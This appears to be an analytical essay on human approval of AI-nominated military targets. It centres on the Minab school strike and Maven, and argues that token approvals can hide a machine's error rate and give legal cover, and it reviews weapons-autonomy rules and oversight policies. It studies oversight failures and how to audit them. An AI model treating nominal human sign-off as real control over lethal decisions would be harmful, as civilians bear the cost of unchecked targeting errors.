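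Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, CNN's sources said. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order made sense for hitting the most dangerous targets, but buildings, whose use can change while their coordinates stay the same, got the least attention. The databases carried warnings that some records were out of date. Senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway, and two sources said they did so for "expediency".

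Officials told Bloomberg that the site entered Maven with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The White House wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. Palantir denies that checking the data or "identifying intelligence deficiencies" is its job, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often work on assumptions that differ from the contract.

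The Pentagon had also cut the staff of its civilian-harm programme. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, traces the programme to 2022. It called for detailed risk analysis and real-time mapping of civilians before an attack. Under Hegseth, the department dismantled most of it in 2025. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though SAN reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory.

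### The UN finding and the US position

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school in Minab was a military target, as the law of war requires. It said this failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. News reports differ on which crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks, which covers this strike and another on the same day, while EconoTimes quotes a finding that the US had made a civilian object the object of an attack. The mission's report is not binding, but investigators could use it in a later prosecution. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, November 2026) begins a legal analysis of whether the available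 evidence establishes a violation of the law of war.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. An administration official said that the US "does not target civilians", and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report and says its own inquiry continues, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months.

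In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Congress was considering provisions to force its release. By early December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently still not published it.

### Relying on one another, or missing reviewers

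Many people handled the target between the database and the launch, and some of them counted on a safeguard that didn't exist, which resembles the case of Sagan's guards. But officials describe reliance on software, whereas premise 2 concerns reliance on a human approver. No official has said that an analyst let the school through because an officer would look at it later, or that Palantir left out a check on old data because people would approve each strike. The staff's mistaken expectation is better evidence of misplaced trust in software than of the carelessness that critics attribute to the approval step.

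CNN's account suggests instead that commanders who saw warnings and went ahead were putting speed first, whatever they thought about later checks. The staff who trusted Maven may have been different people. Warnings may also have appeared on so many records that no one had a particular reason to reopen the one for Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplified existing failures but did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. On either account, the old record and the hurry were enough to put the school at risk.

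Removing the final approval alone would not have saved the school, because the same record would have led to the same strike. The children would have been safer only if people earlier in the chain had responded by rechecking the old records. They had a deadline and more than 1,000 targets, so they probably would not have had time.

The cuts to the civilian-harm team may be more informative. Ten people could give 1,000 planned targets half an hour each in 50 hours, or a little over six working days. One person would need 500 hours, or about 62 working days. These numbers are illustrative, and a sensible team would concentrate on buildings near civilians, but they show how much less could be checked after the cuts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) lists other precautions that US forces had adopted in recent years, including using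 several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is a lawful military objective before approving it.

A team that mapped the civilians around the base might have opened a recent satellite image and seen the playground. The error would have been obvious in the image, but anyone who checked only the database would have repeated it. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the site. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the year. That is weaker evidence about any single strike, and some of those officials had a stake in the programme.

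If these reviewers would have caught the error, Minab is evidence for keeping checks that work. That fits the critics' view that a formality is no substitute for review, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that removing the formality would help. Overconfidence in the remaining approvals might have made the cuts seem safe, but a simpler explanation, based on Allam's account, is that Hegseth had made "lethality" the priority.

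Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues more broadly that there is no evidence that Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths after the military introduced Maven would count against its advocates, but it wouldn't show how much of the increase was due to the approval step rather than to more strikes, looser rules or a different enemy.

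Another American case from the spring of 2026 ended differently. *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Daily Beast article relaying CNN's reporting, describes an analyst who asked an AI chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East and then used AI to write an intelligence report. The report circulated widely and wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Service members were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and found that the claim was false.

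The false report's wide circulation would fit Sagan's argument if each reader assumed that someone earlier had verified it, but nobody has established that readers assumed this. The late check worked because the officials went back to the report's content instead of trusting it because others had passed it on. They also had an unusual reason to look, because a mistake could have started a war with China. Nobody had a comparable reason to check an old naval building on a list of more than 1,000 targets. The Pentagon didn't confirm the episode and said it was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence.

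### What is still unknown about Minab

The most important missing fact is how closely anyone looked at the target. Imagery specialists and lawyers traditionally take part in the process, but the published accounts don't establish whether one of them opened a recent picture of this site, how long the approving commander spent on it, or what the file contained. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but that was his own assessment and doesn't show how carefully the person decided.

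It would also help to know how many nominations commanders refused that day. If they had rejected dozens of other sites with outdated records, the approval was a real check that failed once. If they had rejected none, it was probably close to nominal for errors of this kind. It also matters whether the commander saw the warning on this record. Approving the strike despite the warning is a different mistake from approving it without having seen the warning, even though both lead to the same deaths.

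The inquiry may not settle all of this. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT described the initial review after the strike as surface-level and suggested that the military would have benefited from a more thorough analysis. The officials who have spoken may also have reasons to stress some failures over others. People who defended the civilian-harm programme will naturally notice its absence, and commanders may prefer to talk about software.

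### Changes at Central Command

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to a summary in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the new tools told Bloomberg they had already caught some anomalies. In October the command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm.

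Open-source intelligence addresses the error at Minab, because commercial satellite images showed the playground and the separate entrance. The new software does what some staff wrongly believed Maven already did. Whether it makes targeting safer depends partly on whether staff become less careful because they rely on it, which is Sagan's argument applied to the machine's check instead of the human one.

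Suppose analysts find half of all outdated records and the new tool flags 60 per cent of them, independently of the analysts. If both keep working, 20 outdated records in 100 get through. If the analysts stop looking because the tool now does it, 40 get through. That is better than the 50 the analysts would have missed by themselves, but the force loses two thirds of the improvement it could have had. If the tool flags only 40 per cent and the analysts stop looking, 60 get through, and the force would have been better off without the tool.

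Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases, so a record that it flags for one user stays wrong for the next until someone fixes it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* reports that in October Ryan Costello of the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, pointed to further US attacks that killed civilians in a home on Qeshm Island and at a wedding party in Kuhestak. He did not say whether outdated intelligence or Maven played any part in them. Better flags can also help only if commanders act on them. CNN reports that the databases carried warnings in February too, and that commanders in a hurry approved the targets anyway.

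## How human approval can hide the machine's error rate

Central Command needs to know how often Maven nominates wrong targets to tell whether its changes to the software have helped. Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that human approval makes this error rate harder to learn, because a mistake that an officer approves goes into the files as a human decision. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that algorithmic errors can cascade undetected until people make catastrophic decisions based on false data. On the critics' view, a reviewer who stops few of those errors also helps to hide the rest.

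### From a wrong nomination to a good score

If a machine nominates a community centre as a rocket store and an officer approves the strike, the file records her name, the time and her decision. Unless somebody saved the machine's nomination and the evidence behind it, an investigator reading the file a year later will find only a human judgement. If the officer refuses, the nomination may disappear from the screen and leave no record to count. A manager assessing the machine then has one convenient figure, the share of nominations that officers approved.

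If a machine makes 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and an officer approves 98 per cent of both the valid and the wrong ones, she approves 882 valid targets and 98 wrong ones. A manager who treats each of the 980 approvals as a correct nomination will report that the machine is 98 per cent accurate. It is actually right 90 per cent of the time and makes five times as many errors as he thinks. If the software discards refusals, he will count 980 nominations and 980 approvals and report 100 per cent accuracy.

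As before, *p* and *q* are the shares of valid and invalid targets that a reviewer approves, *d* is the difference between them, and *e* is the share of nominations that are wrong. Then

approval rate = *p* − *e* × *d*.

The machine's errors affect the approval rate only in proportion to *d*. This officer's *d* is zero, so she would approve 98 per cent of the nominations even if half of them were wrong. The first reviewer in the earlier example, whose *d* was 0.03, approves 98.7 per cent when the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the machine's errors doubled, her rate would fall to 98.4 per cent, a change nobody would notice. The careful reviewer's rate, with a *d* of 0.79, would fall from 91.1 to 83.2 per cent, which should alarm anyone watching. But a manager who compared the two reviewers' approval rates without knowing how carefully each looked would conclude that the machine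 worked better for the careless one.

Operators' impressions can mislead in the same way. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg (2024) that a person checks the end of every step that involves AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". Operators would probably have this impression whether or not it was true, because they seldom hear about the errors that weren't obvious. Moore also offered better evidence from exercises in late 2023, in which an AI system that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon "frequently fell short" of people.

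### Approvals as training data

The false score can do further damage if developers treat past approvals as correct answers. Suppose they test a new version by how often it agrees with the officer's 1,000 decisions. The old version nominated all 1,000 targets, so it agrees with her 980 times. An ideal version that nominated only the 900 valid targets would agree with her 884 times, on the 882 valid targets she approved and the two invalid ones she refused. The developers would therefore reject the ideal version. If they trained the new version on her approvals, it would also learn from 98 wrong examples, and if many of those were food deliveries, it would learn to mistake food deliveries for rockets.

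No public account appears to establish that an armed force reuses strike approvals in this way, or that it discards refusals, so this part of premise 3 describes a risk, not a known practice. The Pentagon's purchasing rules do little to prevent it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme through the planning phase of the department's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing direction on how to manage training data, how to trace a model's history, when to retrain it and what to do when its performance declines. Supplementary guidance covers some of this, but programme offices have to interpret it. The study covers only what the rules require, and a careful office could do much better than that.

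### Re-checking a random sample

A force can estimate its machine's error rate without relying on approvals. It draws 200 of the 1,000 nominations at random and gives them to analysts who can consult other sources but see neither the officer's decision nor the machine's score. On average, they will find 20 wrong nominations. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the estimated error rate would be 10 per cent, give or take about 4 points. Even the bottom of that range, 6 per cent, is three times the 2 per cent inferred from the approvals. If each nomination takes two hours to re-check, ten analysts can finish in a working week.

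The analysts must sample nominations, not strikes, because a sample of strikes measures the machine and the officer together. They also need evidence that is independent of the machine's. If 60 of the 100 wrong nominations come from a faulty database that the analysts use too, they will find about eight errors in a sample of 200 and report an error rate of 4 per cent instead of 10. A sample of that size is also likely to miss a rare disaster. If one of the 1,000 nominations is a crowded hospital, the sample will leave it out four times out of five.

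The Israeli army's check of several hundred of Lavender's selections was a sample of this kind. If Abraham's sources are right, the check found an error rate of about 10 per cent, and commanders knew and accepted it, so the approval step didn't hide it from them.

Tests on cases with known answers can also reveal a machine's errors before anyone relies on it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. The software has changed a lot since then. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would make the Pentagon demonstrate that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained human operators. Approval rates can't establish that, because they don't measure the errors of either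 the machine or the operators.

### A strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Moore said that machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024), which cited Bloomberg. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identifies that civilian as Rawi.

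The reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson said that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Both answers could be true if the investigators relied on a file that would not have mentioned AI even if it had been used.

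This is the best public evidence for premise 3, though it has limits. The second answer concerns only whether one strike belonged to a particular group, so it isn't a general admission that the military can't tell when it has used AI. It came from a press office, and classified logs might settle the question. Moore also said that people used Maven to find potential targets and not to verify them, so software may have played little part in choosing the car. Still, two years after the strike, the command that ordered it gave no clear answer about whether a machine had proposed the target. If an autonomous weapon had chosen the car, the machine's role would have been clear. Airwars notes that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert like that of western Iraq, so a clear answer could have been useful to the engineers as well as to Rawi's family.

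The Pentagon's usual inquiries into civilian deaths were not designed to measure the machine's error rate. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of them, says they assess whether a strike harmed civilians and have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. In one released form, CENTCOM's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation 1148* (2022), a commander decides whether it is "more likely than not" that civilian casualties occurred in an alleged 2017 incident at Al Qaim, Iraq, and then whether to order an investigation or close the case because nobody could reasonably discover more.

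Record-keeping has improved in places. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, now attaches a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products, Airwars reports. If the label stays with the product until it reaches the strike file, investigators of newer strikes will be able to tell whether AI generated that intelligence. The Pentagon can also say which software it used in a campaign when it wants to. According to Just Security, its chief digital and AI officer swore in a court filing in June 2026 that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven during the Iran war. US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours in that war, and his statement doesn't show what Grok contributed to any one of them.

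### The Lantos hearing and the bills in Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Oliverio reports that witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA spoke about the limited ability to tell whether AI had contributed to a strike, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, spoke about auditing decisions after the event.

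Of the proposals, auditing bears most directly on premise 3, because an auditor with the right records could separate the machine's errors from the reviewer's. But the hearing could not establish either error rate. The five witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or a supplier, the bodies that could have produced one.

A bill before Congress by Senator Adam Schiff would create better records by requiring semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to distinguish human actions from the machine's. A House bill that three members introduced in July aims to ensure that people make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That alone would not help an investigator, because a file that contains only the final decision can hide the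 machine's errors.

### The inspector general's review

DoD Inspector General (2026), a review dated 13 May, examined how the Pentagon carried out its 2022 plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm. It covers civilian harm in general, not AI, but a force that cannot compare its mistakes will have trouble discovering that software caused several of them.

The plan included a shared data platform where commands would report incidents in a standard format and store what they had learned. The review describes the platform in one place as on track for its first use in October 2025, but reports in another that testers had found it unusable. The Army stopped funding it. The review also found that the Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for harm assessments, such as questions that every assessment should answer and sources it should consider. Without a common question about how the target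 came to be on the list, two commands could investigate the same software error without ever learning that they shared it.

In their own work, the inspectors faced a problem similar to the misleading approval rate. Commands reported their own progress on the plan through a tracking tool, and a policy official said the data in it were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had verified the commands' reports, but the inspectors could not access the tool to confirm this.

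The review concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. According to a separate analysis at Just Security, the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. The Joint Staff replied that the department already complies. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance and said that reviews of the policy were under way. In a July letter, ten Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth that his cuts had left the department unable to meet its legal duties, as The Intercept (2026) reported in August.

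When the review came out, the top US commander in the war with Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out in its May report that the abandoned database could have helped with this. It could have brought together what different commands knew, but someone would still have had to find out what was inside a bombed building.

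### Whether errors would surface without the reviewer

Defenders of the approval step can reply that the machine's error rate is hard to know mainly because it is hard to establish the truth about a strike, and that removing the reviewer doesn't make this any easier. If a machine bombs the community centre on its own, someone must still find out what the trucks were carrying. Human approval did not cause the uncertainty about the February 2024 strikes. There were reports of up to three civilians killed, and of up to five medical workers from an Iraqi militia. The Pentagon accepted one death, and Airwars had to work out whose it was.

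Suppose investigators learn the truth about 10 of the roughly 100 wrong strikes in the earlier example. If an officer approved all the strikes, the investigators may blame her for all 10 errors and count none against the machine. Without her, they count 10 errors in 1,000 strikes, or 1 per cent. The true rate is 10 per cent, so removing her closes only a tenth of the gap between the recorded rate and the true one. This is a strong reply to the claim that the error rate stays secret because of the approval step.

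This objection is weaker against the earlier argument that blaming the officer delays repairs to the machine, because even a few known mistakes can show engineers where to look. But a force can get this benefit without removing the officer by saving the machine's nomination separately from her decision, along with the software version and the evidence she saw. The harm comes from merging the two records, which an approval step makes possible but does not require.

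### What refusals can reveal

A reviewer can also make errors easier to find, because analysts can re-check the nominations she refuses. A fully autonomous system produces no refusals to re-check. The officer who approves 98 per cent regardless refuses 18 valid targets and 2 wrong ones, so her refusals contain no more errors than a random sample would. The reviewer with a *d* of 0.03, whose check is close to nominal, refuses 9 valid targets and 4 wrong ones. Analysts who re-checked those 13 nominations would find four errors, while 13 picked at random would contain one or two. The careful reviewer refuses 89 targets, and 80 of them are wrong.

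To learn from reviewers' refusals, a force has to log each one with the reason for it, have somebody re-check it, and pass the result to the people who maintain the software and the data. An American analyst's 2019 remarks about the school in Minab never reached those people. Refusals expose only the kinds of error that reviewers can see, so they can't replace a random sample. The operators of an autonomous weapon could look for possible errors by running a second program and examining the cases where the two disagree, but programs that learned from the same records would tend to make the same mistakes.

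Premise 3 is therefore strongest for a force that judges its software by approval rates, discards refusals and never has anyone re-check a sample. For such a force, a nominal check replaces an unknown error rate with a false one, which is more dangerous if it encourages a commander to take bigger risks. The premise fails for a force that independently re-checks a sample of nominations and records the machine's role. It is irrelevant where nobody would have measured the errors even without the check. Armed forces seldom publish approval rates or the results of re-checks, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies to Maven today.

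## Legal, political and moral cover

Premise 4 of the critics' argument is that human approval gives strikes legal and moral cover. As explained earlier, this cover leads to more deaths only if premise 6 also holds, that is, if removing the approval would lead to stricter safeguards or a narrower use of AI. Premise 6 is easiest to check in written rules, some of which apply only when no person takes part.

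### One missile in two categories

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, took effect in January 2023. Unless an exemption applies, it requires an autonomous weapon to pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon in the first review. The vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary must approve it in the second.

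A semi-autonomous weapon does not need senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the definition of such a weapon as one that engages only targets or target groups "that have been selected by a human operator". Suppose two missiles run the same targeting software, but one needs an officer's approval before it strikes. Like the reviewer in the earlier example, she approves 96 of every 100 wrong targets. Her missile makes 96 wrong strikes for every 100 the other makes, but it is exempt from the senior review.

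A critic could read the definition to mean that an officer who accepts whatever the software proposes has not selected anything, but a programme office with a deadline has little reason to adopt that reading. The table shows how the directive would probably classify several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software that only recommends targets | Probably not a weapon system | None, because the directive does not apply |
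| Weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| The same weapon with a mode that skips the operator | Autonomous | Required unless another exemption applies |
| Supervised system that intercepts missiles fired at a base | Autonomous | Exempt |
| Weapon that selects and attacks people after activation | Autonomous | Required |

The exemption covers only weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, so a force cannot avoid the review by adding an approval step that it can switch off in an emergency. An exempt weapon must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, and its operators need training. Like every weapon under the directive, it must also allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term, and the Congressional Research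 Service notes that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. The approval step therefore removes only the most senior layer of scrutiny.

It matters more for software such as Maven, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and decides what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that proposal, an officer's approval could decide whether the whole chain from sensor to strike counted as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, arguing that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

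### How strict the stricter category is

The senior review may never have stopped anything. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. Designers may also have kept a person in the loop to avoid the review, as critics would expect, but the spokesperson's answer is equally consistent with all three explanations. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that in January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any system had gone through the review.

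The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver. Dropping the approval step would therefore not be banned, but a commander would need either the review or a waiver reported to Congress.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. He asked what the department would do to limit those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline.

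By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of a new version of the directive, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days. If the revision weakens the senior review, a weapon will gain less from having an approval step, and both premises will be weaker in the United States. If it brings targeting software under the directive, the approval step will matter more.

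### "Without intervention by a human operator"

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the expert group's working definition also depends on whether a person takes part. It covers any weapon that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those steps. It does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening, so on a literal reading, an officer who taps a screen after 20 seconds has intervened.

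The word "can" in the definition may narrow the gap. If a force can switch off the approval requirement in the software, the system can act without a person, so it arguably meets the definition even while the requirement is on. The US directive has a similar effect, because a weapon with an autonomous mode loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

A recent strike shows how hard it can be to tell whether a human selected the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, relaying an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then chose the specific object, apparently propane tanks. The operators intervened by choosing the place, but whether they also selected the target depends on whether the target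 was the station or the tanks.

No treaty yet attaches consequences to the definition. States agreed on its basic elements in September 2026, and in November the review conference in Geneva extended the expert group's work through 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, the group will develop an instrument and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to another Anews report, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

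The wording will matter a great deal if a binding instrument follows. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. If states adopted that ban with the present definition, a machine that picked men from a list and bombed their homes would be illegal. The same machine would probably be legal, or at least outside the ban, if an officer approved its strikes after listening for a male voice. The approval would then give the kind of cover that critics describe, because it would decide whether the force could use the system at all.

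### Rubber stamps in data protection law

European data protection law has dealt with the same problem for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The wording seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having a clerk sign each loan refusal.

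Data protection regulators do not accept a token human check as human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's regulator advised that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that an automated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, an officer who relied heavily on a machine's score would not make the decision her own by approving it.

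The GDPR does not govern air strikes, but it shows that lawmakers and courts can close the loophole without removing the person. They still need a way to recognise token human involvement. Green reports that some guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That is a poor test, because even a perfect reviewer would nearly always agree with a very accurate machine. Counting how many planted errors a reviewer stops, as suggested earlier, would work better.

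US domestic policy also still includes rules against relying "solely" on AI. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests and searches. In September 2026 it revised the policy so that its chief AI officer can grant waivers even for prohibited uses, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy. Because the department can waive the rule, it has less need of a nominal human check to get around it.

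### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green argues more broadly that human oversight policies make bad algorithms acceptable. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and material about risk-scoring tools in American courts and child welfare offices. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that a person must keep discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He compared these requirements with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably meet them.

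Green's example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but relied on judges' discretion to guard against them. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes sentences, which is what the court was worried about. He thinks the court should have examined the software instead of relying on judges' discretion.

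He also describes how officials can use an algorithm and then point to the human role when it is criticised. The Austrian employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff must review. In Detroit, the police chief acknowledged that the force's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, but after a wrongful arrest he blamed poor investigative work. His defence had some merit, because a tool with that error rate can still generate useful leads, but it depended entirely on investigators checking each lead properly.

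In the experiments described earlier, ordinary participants rejected between a fifth and a third of a machine's wrong answers, which supports Green's view that oversight is unreliable but also shows that it isn't worthless. His survey shows that many rules make human involvement a condition for using an algorithm, but not how many agencies would have given up their algorithms without that condition, and premise 6 depends on that comparison. The Wisconsin ruling comes closest to providing that evidence, because the court made discretion part of its reason for allowing the software.

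Green rejects both removing the human and banning government algorithms in general. He would make an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight works, and wait for public approval before using it. The Pentagon's directive nearly reverses this order. It gives its most senior scrutiny to weapons without human approval and exempts weapons with it, without any evidence of how many errors the approver catches.

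### "AI is not making lethal decisions"

Hegseth gave the Senate Armed Services Committee the standard political assurance in the spring of 2026, while Democrats in Congress were asking whether AI had contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. "AI is not making lethal decisions," he said, according to Lyngaas. His statement can be true whether people study each target for an hour or approve it at a glance, so listeners cannot tell from it whether the human check is real or nominal.

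A Pentagon official went further, telling CNN that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which includes a procedure for approving weapons that attack without a person in the loop. The official may have meant that the Pentagon had not yet used such weapons. A member of Congress who heard only the assurance might well believe the rules already required human approval.

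The pattern of claims that Green found in Austria also appears here. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could prosecute more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". Officials credit the software with the speed and point to people as the safeguard, but greater speed leaves those people less time for each target unless the force adds reviewers.

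Villar explains why such assurances might persuade the public. In her view, people regard a war as legitimate partly because they believe that soldiers take care to spare civilians. Many distrust autonomous weapons because they doubt that a machine can take such care. Decision support with a human approver eases that doubt by suggesting that a person has judged each target. Villar calls this legitimacy illusory. By the time the operator sees a target, the software has selected which data to use and assembled them into a profile ready for attack, so the operator lacks the context to judge whether the target is lawful.

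One of Villar's examples is a civilian who takes part in fighting. He loses his protection only while he is doing so, and an attacker must judge from the circumstances whether he is fighting now. A list of features that match a profile may not show whether he is. Villar accepts software that only displays the information it has gathered and leaves people to work out who is a lawful target, but she objects to software that nominates targets itself.

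That distinction is less clear in practice. An operator who receives a nomination together with live video and the intercepted calls may know more than one who has only a screen full of unsorted data. In the aircraft experiment, military cadets rejected most of a machine's wrong answers when the evidence was in front of them. Villar's argument therefore applies best to systems like Lavender as Abraham's sources described it. She also does not measure how much the public's acceptance depends on the human approver. Speed is another obvious reason, apart from appearances, for armed forces to adopt decision support.

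The political cover has also been incomplete. Lawmakers kept asking about Minab after Hegseth's assurance, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill included provisions on human judgement. But according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill did not specify what that judgement would involve. If Congress enacts such a provision without a definition, a token approval may be enough to satisfy it, and officials could then cite the law as well as the officer's approval. Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

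### What happened when a supplier drew the line

Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons shows what can happen when a rule does depend on human approval. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon proposed contract changes removing the safeguards against that use and against domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic rejected the changes. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions, and Hegseth called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic". The dispute went to court.

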